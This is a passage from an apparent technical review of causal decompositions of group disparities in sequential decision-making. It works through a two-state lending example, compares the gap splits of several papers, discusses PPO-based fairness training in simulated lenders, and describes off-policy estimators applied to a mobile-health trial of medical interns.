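The first term in the brackets is the largest difference between the groups' rewards for the same state and decision. In the second, $\bar{d}_\pi$ is the average difference between the policies for the two groups, and $R$ is an upper bound on the size of any reward. The third measures how differently the groups divide their time between states. If $\mu_s$ is the share of time that group *s* spends in each state, we can average a function over the states using each group's shares as weights. The third term is the largest difference between the two groups' averages for any function in a chosen class $\mathcal F$, which must include both groups' average rewards.

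Chi and colleagues' decomposition is an upper bound on the gap, so its terms need not add up to the gap. The lending example has two rounds, so a factor of 2 replaces $1/(1-\gamma)$. The reward term is 0.4, the policy term is zero and the visit term is at least 0.015, so the bound is at least 2 × 0.415 = 0.83, nearly five times the actual gap of 0.17. The reward term comes from refusals in High, which never happen under the learned policy.

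The bound also ignores the direction of each difference. Based on the theorem, Chi and colleagues train policies to make the groups' state visits more alike. This approach depends on their assumption that the groups' rewards are about the same. In the lending example, the groups gain different amounts in the same states, and the difference in visits narrows the gap by 0.03. If the groups had the same state visits but kept their current gains in each state, the bound would fall but the gap would rise to 0.20.

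If the groups have equal rewards and policies, only the visit term remains. Chi and colleagues' simplified formula for this case omits the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. Without that factor, the bound can fail, as it does in their example of the two inescapable states.

### Splitting what the treatment contributes

Yu and Elwert (2023), in *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, do obtain an exact causal split without changing anyone's group. They consider one treatment, such as a college degree, and ask how it contributes to an observed gap, such as that between the adult incomes of children from richer and poorer families. Let $D$ be 1 for a treated person and 0 for an untreated one, $Y^0$ the person's outcome without treatment, and $\tau$ the effect of treatment on them. The gap between groups A and B is then

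$$\begin{aligned}
&\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_A[Y^0] - \mathbb{E}_B[Y^0]}_{\text{baseline}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_B[\tau]\,(\mathbb{E}_A[D] - \mathbb{E}_B[D])}_{\text{prevalence}}\\
&+ \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_A[D]\,(\mathbb{E}_A[\tau] - \mathbb{E}_B[\tau])}_{\text{effect}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_A(D,\tau) - \mathrm{Cov}_B(D,\tau)}_{\text{selection}}.
\end{aligned}$$

The baseline part is the gap that would exist if nobody were treated, so it is the one-decision counterpart of SPE. The prevalence part reflects the groups' different treatment rates, and the effect part reflects their different average benefits from treatment. Yu and Elwert add a selection part, which is positive if treatment goes more reliably to the people who benefit most in A than in B.

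In the second round of the lending example, the gap in gains is 0.07. The baseline is 0.06, prevalence contributes 0.012, effect 0.0455 and selection −0.0475. The last three add up to 0.01, which is the second round's share of DPE. This total is small because effect and selection nearly cancel. Loans help A more on average, but the bank lends most freely in High, where members of A benefit least and members of B benefit most. If the bank gave out the same number of loans in each group by lottery, the selection part would disappear and the second-round gap would grow to 0.1175.

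With more than one round, the baseline no longer matches SPE. The first round's loans have already affected who is in High, so the baseline of 0.06 includes the IPE of 0.02 and the SPE of 0.04. Yu and Elwert's split also depends on some choices. It weights the difference in treatment rates by B's average benefit, but it could use A's instead. Swapping the labels "treated" and "untreated" changes the baseline and effect parts, much as a different reference policy changes Lear and Zhang's split.

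All these methods assume that researchers can measure the gap. A bank never sees whether refused applicants would have repaid, and may use predictions instead. Valdrighi and colleagues add this source of error to the direct and indirect influences of a policy. Suppose the bank refuses 40 per cent of a group and overestimates the refused applicants' repayment rate by 10 percentage points. Its estimate for the whole group is then 4 points too high. A new policy can change the measured gap just by changing whom the bank refuses.

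### Whether group membership can be a cause

Yu and Elwert avoid interventions on group partly because they think the effects of group membership may be ill-defined. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue this in detail in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*. Causal diagrams rely on *modularity*, the assumption that each mechanism can be changed without disturbing the others. A well-known study from the 1970s found that the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44 per cent of male graduate applicants and 35 per cent of female ones. The gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. The standard diagram has one arrow from sex to choice of department and another from sex to admission. To find the direct effect, one imagines sending everyone to the same department and changing only their sex.

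Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that this treats sex as a trait that exists apart from its social consequences. In their view, many supposed effects of sex are part of what it means to be a woman or a man in a given society. The same problem could arise in lending. If insecure work is part of belonging to the disadvantaged group, then someone moved to the advantaged group who keeps their insecure work has not fully changed groups. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) repeats a thought experiment by Kilbertus about a pregnant woman whose job application fails. It is unclear whether her male counterpart was born male, only seemed male to the employer, or is a pregnant man.

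One reply is to intervene on something narrower. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) describes experiments that randomise the names on job applications as interventions on one aspect of race, how others perceive it. Kilbertus and others propose changing proxies such as names, visual features or the language a person speaks at home. *Fairness Through Causal Awareness* (2018) argues that even an unchangeable attribute can have effects, and cites Sen and Wasow's view of race as a bundle of parts, some of which can change. But it notes that people acquire many such attributes at conception, so every other recorded variable comes later. The effect of group on credit would then include effects that pass through a lifetime of schooling, housing and work.

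Narrow interventions, such as changing the name on a loan application, suit the loan decision better than the long-run gap. A different name may change what a loan officer does, but it won't make the applicant's wages more secure or a default less likely. In the lending example, the whole gap comes from the groups' different chances of moving between states, which a change of name would not affect.

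In a more ambitious reply, *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) treats race as a higher-level description of many lower-level features, just as "red" is a higher-level description of shades such as crimson and scarlet. If a bird has learned to peck at anything red, redness causes the pecking, even though every red object is some particular shade. Changing a person's race in the model likewise means changing the features that constitute it, so the model can treat race as a cause even though race cannot change separately from those features. The model must also be causally consistent, meaning that lower-level changes that count as the same change of race have at least approximately the same effect on the outcome.

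This makes the effects definable, but researchers still have to state which features constitute the group, and Mossé and colleagues accept that this choice is partly moral. For example, the influence of insecure work on repayment is a direct effect of group if insecure work is part of belonging to $s^-$, and an indirect effect if it is a consequence of belonging to $s^-$. Deng and colleagues remark that one can estimate effects of identity under suitable assumptions even though nobody can manipulate it. That addresses the practical problem but not Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection, which concerns what manipulating identity would mean.

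Lear and Zhang's split is much less exposed. They assume that setting a person's group gives the same probabilities as observing it, so DPE, IPE and SPE compare policies among the actual members of each group and subtract the results. Dropping the intervention on group would not change any of the numbers.

This holds even for the version of *C* that includes the groups' unequal start. Lear and Zhang define it by asking what each person's starting standing would have been in the other group, and they use a simulation to estimate the answers. But since each gain is a difference of scores, the starting term for group *s* is simply

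$$G_s = \mathbb{E}[q_s(x_1) \mid s] - \mathbb{E}[q_s(x_1)],$$

the group's average starting score minus the average for everyone on the same scale. Neither average requires anyone to change groups.

| Split | Result in the two-state example | Role of changing a person's group |
|---|---|---|
| Lear and Zhang | DPE 0.11, IPE 0.02, SPE 0.04 | In the notation only |
| Zhang and Bareinboim, for final standing | Direct 0.10, indirect 0.07, spurious 0 | Essential |
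| Deng and colleagues | Direct 0.20, indirect −0.03 | Essential to the causal reading |
| Hu and Zhang, with added arrows | Short-term 0, long-term 0.05 | Essential to the causal reading |
| Chi and colleagues | Gap no larger than 0.83 | None |
| Yu and Elwert, second round only | Baseline 0.06, treatment 0.01 | None |

Someone who rejects the idea of intervening on group could still use Deng and colleagues' figures as a description. The 0.20 is the average difference in gains between people in A and B who are in the same state and receive the same decision, weighted by how often those states and decisions occur in B. They could not interpret it as what would happen to someone who changed groups. Zhang and Bareinboim's split would be less useful to them, because it needs such interventions to separate the causal effects of group from the spurious effect.

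Some questions do require an effect of group membership. In a 2020 decision on sex discrimination that Mossé and colleagues quote, the US Supreme Court described a test that "directs us to change one thing at a time" and see whether the outcome changes. A claimant under that test needs to show an effect of group membership, and a large DPE would not help. But a regulator who wants to know whether a lending programme widens a gap can compare policies within each group, without settling what it would mean for a borrower to belong to another group.

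## What simulation experiments show

A regulator comparing policies within each group must know how people would fare under policies that no bank has tried. Palit and colleagues point out that measuring long-term harm on real borrowers would mean deploying rules expected to fail. Ordinary credit records help little, because they usually come from a single acceptance rule and do not follow repeated interactions. Researchers have therefore tested their splits on simulated borrowers.

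### The simulated bank

Lear and Zhang adapted a lending simulator that D'Amour and colleagues published in 2020. At each step the simulator draws an applicant's group, then a credit level from that group's current distribution, then whether the applicant would repay a loan. It also draws the credit drift $\delta$ (−1, 0 or 1), which stands for everything that changes a person's credit apart from the bank. The policy is a neural network that sees the group and the credit level, but not the drift or the ability to repay. The applicant's next level is

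$$x_{t+1} = \begin{cases} x_t + \delta + 1 & \text{if approved and repaid},\\ x_t + \delta - 1 & \text{if approved and defaulted},\\ x_t + \delta & \text{if refused}. \end{cases}$$

A borrower who repays can therefore rise two levels in one step, and one who defaults can stay where they were.

DPE, IPE and SPE are defined by following one person through many rounds, but the simulator draws a new applicant each time and moves a small share of the group from the applicant's old level to the new one. The totals still make sense because each move changes the group's average score by the applicant's gain times the share moved, so the sum of the gains is proportional to the change in that average. Oddly, credit drifts only for people who apply.

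Lear and Zhang divide the cubic gains by the largest possible value of a one-level move, which is 271 on a scale from 1 to 10. Cubing makes loans to very risky borrowers look beneficial. Leaving drift aside, for a borrower at level 2, a rise to level 3 adds 19 before rescaling and a fall to level 1 subtracts 7, so a loan counts as beneficial if the borrower repays more than 27 per cent of the time. The threshold in Liu and colleagues' simulation was two thirds.

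Lear and Zhang ran the simulator in three settings:

| Setting | Repayment rates fitted to | Starting levels | Credit drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home Credit data | Higher on average for $s^+$ | Same for both groups |
| 2 | Lending Club data | Higher on average for $s^+$ | Same for both groups |
| 3 | Not stated | Same for both groups | More often down, less often up, for $s^-$ |

Lear and Zhang fitted one logistic regression to data from Home Credit, a consumer lender, and another to data from Lending Club, which was a peer-to-peer lending market. They used each model's predicted repayment rate at each credit level. The borrowers' behaviour is therefore synthetic, apart from the link between credit level and repayment.

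### Training for profit and a smaller gap

Both of Lear and Zhang's methods build on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The simulated bank lends for a while under its present policy and records which decisions earned more than expected. The algorithm then makes those decisions more likely, with a penalty for straying far from the old policy. The full objective is

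$$J = L^{\mathrm{UTIL}} - \beta^{KL} L^{KL} - \beta^{C}\,\hat{C}^2 - \beta^{\Lambda} \Lambda.$$

The first term rewards profit and the second penalises large policy changes. $\hat{C}$ is an estimate of the gain gap, $\Lambda$ is the penalty for giving people with similar benefits unequal chances, and the $\beta$s are weights the researcher chooses. Lear and Zhang use the name PPO-C for the version without $\Lambda$ and PPO-Cb for the version with it.

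Because the penalty depends on the square of the gap, each further reduction lowers the penalty by less as the gap shrinks. Suppose each unit of reduction costs the bank $p$ in profit. Under PPO-C, the bank stops reducing the gap $C$ when the resulting drop in the penalty no longer exceeds the lost profit, at $C = p/(2\beta^C)$. A larger weight $\beta^C$ leaves a smaller gap, but some gap remains as long as closing it costs money.

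The estimate $\hat{C}$ also differs from *C* because it averages the gain still to come over all the steps in a batch of data, whereas *C* counts all the gain from the first round onwards. In the two-state example, the gap in gain still to come is 0.17 at the start and 0.07 with one round left, so $\hat{C}$ would be 0.12. Late gains count more heavily than early ones in $\hat{C}$ because they are still to come at more of the steps.

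Lear and Zhang compared their methods with three others. The first is PPO trained only for profit. The second, A-PPO, comes from Yu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*. It changes the estimated advantage of each decision. If $F_t$ measures unfairness at step $t$ and $\omega$ is the amount the designer will tolerate, the new advantage is

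$$\hat{A}_\beta = \beta_0 \hat{A} + \beta_1 \min(0,\, \omega - F_t) + \beta_2 \min(0,\, F_t - F_{t+1}),$$

where the last term applies only if $F_t$ exceeds $\omega$. A decision thus loses credit if unfairness is above the limit, and loses more if unfairness then grows. Lear and Zhang used this method to enforce equality of opportunity.

The third method, F-PPO-L, comes from *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Lear and Zhang, 2024). It also adjusts the advantage, but aims to reduce the 1-Wasserstein distance between the groups' credit levels. This is the smallest average distance people would have to move along the scale for one group's distribution to match the other's.

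### Profit, the gap and its parts

Lear and Zhang averaged each result over several training runs because performance varied a lot between runs. They plot the results without giving a table of values, so the direction of each result below is clearer than its size.

PPO-C earned about as much as the other methods. Adding the benefit penalty tended to lower profit, although PPO-Cb still earned a respectable profit in Setting 2, where A-PPO did poorly. Both of Lear and Zhang's methods produced smaller gain gaps than the three alternatives. They acknowledge that this was expected, because only their methods were trained to reduce that gap. PPO-Cb achieved a smaller gap than PPO-C in Setting 1 and a similar one in Settings 2 and 3.

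A harder test used the version of *C* that includes the groups' unequal starting points. In Settings 1 and 2, both methods ended with smaller Wasserstein distances between the groups than the alternatives did, including F-PPO-L, which is trained to reduce that distance. This result was not guaranteed, because *C* compares only average scores.

Lear and Zhang plotted DPE, IPE and SPE during training in Settings 1 and 2. DPE changed more than IPE under both methods, and PPO-Cb reduced DPE more clearly than IPE. They conclude that training reduces a policy's immediate impact more effectively than its delayed impact. In a separate comparison, when they raised the weight on the benefit penalty, chances became more equal among people with similar benefits and DPE fell.

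### Why DPE moved more than IPE

The cubic scale suggests a simpler explanation of the first pattern. Suppose that drift is upwards a quarter of the time and downwards a quarter of the time. An untreated person at level $x$ then has an expected gain of $1.5x$ before rescaling. Away from the ends of the scale, the delayed part of one group's value becomes

$$V_{PS,s} - V_{\pi_0,s} = 1.5 \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(\mathbb{E}_\pi[x_t] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[x_t]\bigr).$$

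It depends only on how far lending raises the group's average level in each round, at a fixed value of 1.5 per level.

For an applicant at level 5 who repays with probability 0.8, refusal gives an expected gain of 7.5 and approval gives 69. The benefit of approval is therefore 61.5, which counts toward the direct part. The loan also raises the applicant's expected level by 0.6, which adds 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 to the delayed part for each remaining round. The delayed part would take about 68 more rounds to equal the direct part. Any change in lending therefore affects the direct part far more than the delayed part unless the process is very long, regardless of the training algorithm. With an evenly spaced scale, there would be almost no delayed part for training to change.

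This explanation assumes balanced drift, and Lear and Zhang do not give the probabilities they used. If credit drifts down three eighths of the time and up one eighth, a person at level 6 loses on average 6.75 more in a round without a loan than a person at level 5, because falls from higher levels are larger. The delayed part of a loan's effect is then larger and usually negative. IPE could therefore be substantial in Setting 3, where drift differs between the groups, but Lear and Zhang show the three parts only for Settings 1 and 2. Repeating the experiment with an evenly spaced scale and several kinds of drift would show how much of the pattern comes from the scoring.

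Training cannot change SPE, because the learned policy does not appear in its formula. Any change in an estimate of SPE during training must be noise. To bring *C* to zero, the bank has to make DPE and IPE add up to minus SPE, creating a gap in the other direction.

In Setting 3 this could require very unequal lending. Suppose both groups are at level 5 and repay with probability 0.8, but the balanced drift applies to $s^+$ and the mostly downward drift to $s^-$. Without loans, members of $s^+$ gain 7.5 in the round and members of $s^-$ lose 11.5. If the bank approves half of $s^+$, it must approve 88 per cent of $s^-$ to equalise the round's gains, even though a loan benefits $s^-$ slightly less (56.25 against 61.5). The two penalties in PPO-Cb would then conflict.

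The fall in DPE under a stronger benefit penalty also calls for caution. Lear and Zhang appear to have used the same repayment rate for both groups at each credit level in Settings 1 and 2. If so, a loan at a given level benefits both groups equally, which makes it easier to combine benefit fairness with a small DPE. In the two-state example, where loans help the groups differently, enforcing benefit fairness raised DPE. The simulations show that the penalty can reduce DPE, but they don't cover the cases where, according to the formulas, it might fail.

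The cubic scale favours the group that starts higher, even when both groups are treated equally. At a repayment rate of 0.8 and with no drift, a loan is worth about 14 at level 2 and 140 at level 8. A positive DPE in Settings 1 and 2 may therefore partly reflect the choice to weight progress near the top more heavily.

### Testing a split between groups

Deng and colleagues had already tested their own split between direct and indirect effects of group membership, first on an artificial reward that depended on group, state and decision with equal weights. The two parts added up to the gap, as they must. When the weights were large, the direct effect dominated, which they took to suggest that the inequality came mainly from the environment.

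That conclusion depends on the order of the comparison. When the weights are 3 and the constant term is zero, the paper's formulas assign about 90 per cent of the gap to the direct effect. Changing the state and decision before the group would reduce that share to less than 1 per cent. Either change alone makes the reward almost certain, so whichever is made first accounts for nearly all of the gap.

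A second set of experiments tested whether the method can detect an environment that treats two groups differently when their states and decisions are the same. In the main simulator, an agent divides resources between two sites to deal with incidents such as rat infestations. A site's incident rate falls if the agent resolves more than half of its incidents and rises otherwise. Deng and colleagues varied the two sites' advantages in rewards over an 8 × 8 grid of environments, and did the same for transitions. The estimated direct effects were close to zero when the sites had equal advantages and grew as the advantages diverged. A lending simulator gave similar results.

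These tests show that the estimates respond to a consistent advantage, but they leave out unfair environments in which opposite effects cancel.

Deng and colleagues compared their planning algorithm, InsightFair, with three versions of an existing planner called PETS, averaging results over five random seeds. The original PETS does not account for fairness, Fair-A makes the same decisions for both groups, and Fair-S is designed to equalise their states. In the resource simulator with unfair dynamics, InsightFair had a slightly lower return than PETS and Fair-A but a much smaller gap in returns between groups. Fair-S also reduced the gap but lowered performance more. In the lending simulator, InsightFair had the smallest gap and a comparable return, while Fair-A performed worst because it could not adapt to the groups' different circumstances.

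Deng and colleagues also tried fair environments in which one group began ahead. InsightFair stopped treating the groups differently once their states were close, but PETS kept treating them differently. In the lending version, Fair-A treated the groups identically throughout, yet the difference in their states grew. The experiments thus support using information about the environment when choosing a policy, at least if the agent can learn that information by trying decisions freely.

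### Later simulations

Nobody appears to have published a replication of Lear and Zhang's measurements of DPE, IPE and SPE. In a later paper, *Algorithmic recourse in sequential decision-making for long-term fairness*, Gumucio and Lu Zhang (2026) leave the decision rule unchanged and instead recommend steps that individuals can take to improve their chances, such as a training course for a job seeker. They measure the long-run difference between groups with a Wasserstein distance and do not split it by cause.

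Palit and colleagues offer the most relevant new evidence on penalising a gap in results. They trained each lender with ten random seeds, and most of the lenders below used an algorithm that takes into account how people's willingness to apply responds to past decisions:

| Training goal | Profit (millions) | Wealth gap | Men's wealth growth relative to women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
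| Profit and equality of opportunity | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Profit and a small wealth gap | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |
| Profit and a small wealth gap, ignoring responses | 0.37 | 745 | 0.19 |

The third row supports Lear and Zhang's choice to penalise the long-run gap itself. The fourth row shows that the same penalty can fail with an algorithm that does not account for how people respond. In that row, the lender earned little, and women's wealth grew about five times as fast as men's. Lear and Zhang's PPO does not account for such responses either, but this does no harm in their simulator because the same kinds of people keep applying whatever the bank does.

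The two papers also weight the penalty differently. Lear and Zhang fix the weight in advance, while Palit and colleagues raise it while the lender misses its target and lower it once the lender succeeds. Under equality of opportunity, the weight soon fell to its minimum, but under the wealth-gap penalty it changed throughout because unequal application rates kept widening the gap.

Averages over training runs can also mislead. One lender in the same study, trained to help whichever group had the lower approval rate among creditworthy applicants, had a mean wealth gap of 208 and a standard deviation of 1,329. That standard deviation is too large for ten positive gaps with that mean, so some runs must have favoured women and others men. The typical gap, in either direction, was as large as under the profit-only lender. *C* can also be positive or negative, so a small average over several runs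 would not prove that each policy was fair.

### What the simulator supplies

Such simulations can show that a penalty reduces the gap under stated conditions and that the parts change with training as the formulas predict. The three parts add up to *C* even with the wrong hybrid policy, so calculating DPE twice, once from the value functions and once from state visits and benefits, would test the code better than checking the sum.

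Success in a simulator is also weak evidence that a bank could estimate the parts from its own records. Once the simulator has drawn an applicant's drift and ability to repay, its transition rule gives the next credit level both with and without a loan, so the benefit and the untreated gain can be calculated for every applicant. A real bank sees only the result of the decision it made, and it does not know the probabilities needed to calculate the result of the alternative.

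The test designed by Valdrighi and colleagues is more realistic in that the lender learns whether an applicant would repay only if it approves the loan. They prove that a lender can eliminate the measured difference between approved applicants from two groups while a difference remains in the whole population. For equality of opportunity, the measured difference is always zero because everyone in the sample has been approved. Their algorithm predicts the missing outcomes and limits the error those predictions can introduce. In partly synthetic environments, it came close to the fairness and performance of a lender that could see every applicant's true outcome. However, it could approve some applicants in order to learn about them, which an analyst working from a bank's old records cannot do.

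## Estimating each part from recorded data

A bank that has run its learned policy on both groups can measure the gain gap by averaging. To split the gap, it must also estimate what would have happened without loans, which its records only partly cover. Suppose the bank has recorded every person's group, state and decision in all *T* rounds.

### What each value requires

The learned policy's value for a group is the average total gain of that group's members, so the bank can compute it without a causal model.

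The hybrid value depends on the states people visit under the learned policy and on the untreated gain in each of those states. The records show which states people visit, and the bank can estimate the untreated gain in each state from the people it refused there. The bank only needs to look one round ahead, so it does not matter if a refused applicant gets a loan the following year.

The reference value is harder to estimate because it depends on a whole future without loans. Averaging over the people whom the bank refused every time gives the wrong answer in the two-state example. Anyone who climbs to High after a first refusal gets a loan in the second round, so everyone refused twice was still in Low. Their average gain is 0.10 in both groups, whereas the true reference values are 0.18 for A and 0.14 for B. Using this average would make SPE zero instead of 0.04.

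The bank should instead estimate where people in each state go after a single refusal, and chain these estimates using the Bellman equation for the reference policy.

| Part | What the bank must estimate | What must hold | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole gap, *C* | Average total gain in each group | The bank can see everyone's final state | Refused applicants vanish from the records |
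| DPE | The same averages, plus the untreated gain in each state people visit under the learned policy | Consistency, no hidden causes, and some refusals in each of those states | The policy approves everyone in some state |
| SPE | Moves after a refusal in each state people would reach without loans | The same conditions for those states, plus the Markov property | People rarely reach those states under the learned policy |
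| IPE | The hybrid and reference values | Everything needed for DPE and SPE | The errors are larger than the difference between the two values |

The failure in the first row is practical. A lender sees whether its own borrowers repay or default, but refused applicants may never come back. To follow those who don't, the lender would need outside data, such as credit bureau records.

### The assumptions behind the estimates

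*Consistency* means that the next state in a person's record is the one they would have reached if an intervention had imposed the same decision. It fails if "refused" covers different experiences, such as a flat rejection and an invitation to reapply next month. It also fails if a loan to one person changes another person's prospects.

The second assumption is that no hidden factor affects both the decision and what happens next. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, point out that this held in a medical trial they analysed because the algorithm that chose the treatments used only recorded information. It also holds for a bank that always follows a policy based only on recorded information. It may fail if loan officers can override the policy, because they may act on something that is not in the records.

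The Markov property allows the bank to combine estimates from single rounds into a long-run estimate. If it fails, data on people with a history of loans are unreliable for predicting what would happen without lending.

Coverage means that the records contain refusals in every state where the bank needs to know what happens to refused people. Because the reference policy never lends, coverage fails in states where the bank approves everyone, but not in states where it refuses everyone. A simple credit-score cut-off therefore breaks coverage at every score above the cut-off.

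The two-state example has this defect too, since the learned policy lends to everyone in High. Let $a$ and $b$ be the untreated gains in High for groups A and B. The records supply every other number, and the parts are

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{DPE} &= 0.18 - 0.3a + 0.2b\\
\mathrm{IPE} &= -0.01 + 0.2a - 0.1b\\
\mathrm{SPE} &= 0.1a - 0.1b.
\end{aligned}$$

The true values, $a = -0.1$ and $b = -0.5$, give the earlier results of 0.11, 0.02 and 0.04. But the bank has never refused anyone in High, so its records are consistent with any values of $a$ and $b$ from −1 to 0, and DPE could lie anywhere between −0.02 and 0.48. More data would not help, because the bank would also give loans to all further applicants in High.

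The bank could restore coverage by refusing a few applicants at random. If each group had 1,000 members and the bank refused 5 per cent of those in High, it would refuse about 15 members of A and 10 of B in the second round. With so few refusals, the sampling error in $a$ and $b$ alone would give IPE a standard error of about 0.022, slightly more than IPE itself. Each member of B refused in High would also lose an expected 0.4 in gain, which is hard to justify for a better estimate.

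Data on refusals can also come from decision-makers who differ in strictness. Valdrighi and colleagues describe a proposal by Lakkaraju and others (2017) for settings where some officials are stricter than others. Data from the lenient officials help to predict how a new decision rule would perform on people whom stricter officials turn away. A bank splitting a gain gap would instead need data from strict loan officers on applicants whom the policy would approve. This works only if strict and lenient officers see similar applicants. Lakkaraju and others also did not consider decisions that change later data.

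### Three ways to estimate the values

Ge and colleagues used the same kind of hybrid process and developed ways to estimate its value. Within one group, their immediate and delayed effects are Lear and Zhang's direct and delayed parts, expressed as long-run averages per round.

Ge and colleagues then divide each effect by whether it passes through a mediator such as sleep. They call an effect "direct" if it bypasses the mediator, so their "delayed direct effect" belongs to the delayed part of Lear and Zhang's split. Dividing the delayed effect raises the recanting-witness problem, which they avoid by drawing the mediator at random from the distribution that the policy would produce. The lending split has no mediator within a round, so it does not need this step.

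**Modelling.** The first approach is to model the process and calculate the values from the model. When the data come from the learned policy itself, the hybrid value for a group of $N_s$ people is

$$\hat V_{PS,s} = \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\hat u_s(x_{it}),$$

where $x_{it}$ is person *i*'s state in round *t* and $\hat u_s$ is the estimated untreated gain. For the reference value, the bank also has to model moves after a refusal. With ten credit levels, it could use a simple table of frequencies. Ge and colleagues allow for continuous states by approximating the value function with flexible curves and solving the Bellman equation for the curves' coefficients. The weakness of this approach is that an error in the model goes straight into the answer.

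**Reweighting.** The second approach uses the gains that refused people actually had, giving more weight to people whom the bank was unlikely to refuse. Let $g_{it}$ be person *i*'s gain in round *t*, and let $\mathbf{1}\{d_{it}=d^0\}$ equal 1 if the bank refused them and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\hat V_{PS,s} = \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\frac{\mathbf{1}\{d_{it}=d^0\}}{\pi(d^0 \mid x_{it}, s)}\,g_{it}.$$

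In Low, the bank refuses half the applicants, so each refused person counts twice, once for themselves and once for someone who got a loan. In High, the formula would require dividing by zero, which is the same coverage problem.

The reference value needs larger weights because the learned policy has also changed which states people are in. The older method weights each person's whole sequence of decisions. If the bank refuses people half the time, someone refused ten rounds in a row gets a weight of 2 to the tenth power, or 1,024, and everyone who ever had a loan gets a weight of zero. The estimate then depends on a few people, and each further round halves their number and doubles their weight. Ge and colleagues call this the curse of horizon.

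They avoid it with a method that Liu and others proposed in 2018, which weights states instead of sequences. Each gain gets the weight

$$\frac{\text{chance of being in } x \text{ under the reference policy}}{\text{chance of being in } x \text{ under the learned policy}} \times \frac{1}{\pi(d^0 \mid x, s)}.$$

In the second round of the lending example, 90% of group A would be in Low without loans, and 70% are there under the learned policy. A refused member of A in Low therefore gets a weight of (0.9/0.7) × 2, or about 2.6, compared with 4 if the bank weights the sequence of two refusals. The difference is small after two rounds but much larger after twenty, because the new weight always contains only one decision probability, while the sequence weight contains one for each round. The bank can use people who reached Low after a loan to represent people who never had one because, by the Markov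 property, only the present state matters. The weights can still be large for a state that few people reach under the learned policy but many would reach without lending.

The bank has to estimate the ratio of state visits because it has never seen the reference policy in use. For a process that has settled into a steady pattern, Ge and colleagues look for weights that make the weighted distribution of people's next states match that of their present states, a balance condition that the correct weights must satisfy.

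**Combining the two.** The third approach starts from the model's prediction and uses weighted data to correct it:

$$\hat V_{PS,s} = \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\left[\hat u_s(x_{it}) + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{d_{it}=d^0\}}{\pi(d^0 \mid x_{it}, s)}\bigl(g_{it} - \hat u_s(x_{it})\bigr)\right].$$

Suppose the model puts the untreated gain in Low at 0.2 when the truth is 0.1. Refused people in Low will gain 0.1 less than predicted on average, and the correction subtracts that amount. If the model is right, the errors average zero, and wrong weights don't bias the estimate. The estimate is correct in large samples if either the model or the weights are correct, a property called double robustness. A bank that records its own policy's probabilities knows the weights in this formula exactly. It can use a rough model for the hybrid value and lose only some precision, as long as it has coverage.

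The reference value lacks this guarantee because the bank has to estimate the ratio of state visits. Ge and colleagues prove that their combined estimators are doubly robust for the delayed effects and triply robust for the immediate effects, because modelling the mediator gives one more way to get a correct estimate. They also prove that these estimators reach the lowest possible variance in large samples if the errors in the underlying models shrink faster than one over the fourth root of the number of people. Many machine-learning methods can achieve this, though their errors would shrink too slowly if they carried over directly into the estimate.

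In simulated data resembling a trial of phone notifications, the combined estimators had little bias for any of the four effects, and their errors shrank as the data grew. The modelling and reweighting estimators of the delayed effects stayed biased even in larger samples. Methods that treated each round as a separate experiment did worse than the new estimators whenever decisions affected later states. Luo, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Multivariate Dynamic Mediation Analysis under a Reinforcement Learning Framework*, found the same with several mediators. In one simulation with 100 people and 100 time points, their method's 95 per cent confidence intervals for one mediator's effect contained the true value 93 per cent of the time, but the intervals never contained it when they ignored the carry-over between time points.

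All of this depends on recording every state variable that carries effects forward. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) notes that without such records, the variance of general-purpose methods, including doubly robust ones, usually grows exponentially with the number of rounds. *Estimating Dynamic Infinitesimal Policy Effects under Sequential Unconfoundedness* (2026) recommends estimating only the effect of slight changes to the policy already in use. For example, a bank could estimate how the gap would change if it lent slightly less often, and this estimate would be much more reliable than an estimate of the gap without any lending. It would help the bank adjust its policy, but it would not give DPE, IPE and SPE, because these require a comparison with no lending at all.

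### The trial of medical interns

Ge and colleagues applied their estimators to a trial of 1,565 American medical interns, who are doctors in their first year of training. Each week for six months in 2018, the trial's researchers randomly assigned every intern to phone app notifications meant to improve mood, activity or sleep, or to no notifications. The interns rated their mood every day, and wristbands recorded their steps and sleep. *Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns* (NeCamp, Sen and colleagues, 2020) describes the design.

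Randomisation deals with hidden causes and provides plenty of single weeks without notifications, but it does not provide interns who went without them throughout. If the four options were equally likely, an intern's chance of drawing "none" 26 times in a row was about one in 4.5 quadrillion. Sequence weighting is therefore unworkable over long periods.

Ge and colleagues compared a control policy that sends no notifications with two other policies. One is the trial's own policy, which they describe as sending notifications with a constant probability of 0.75. The other was learned from the trial data and uses the intern's latest mood. The outcome is the daily mood score, the state is the previous score, and the mediators are steps and sleep. Standard errors are in brackets.

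| Effect on average mood | Trial's policy | Mood-dependent policy |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate, not through steps or sleep | −0.007 (0.007) | 0.018 (0.006) |
| Immediate, through steps or sleep | −0.000 (0.001) | −0.001 (0.001) |
| Delayed, not through steps or sleep | −0.085 (0.034) | 0.077 (0.030) |
| Delayed, through steps or sleep | −0.008 (0.004) | −0.005 (0.005) |
| Total | −0.100 (0.041) | 0.090 (0.037) |

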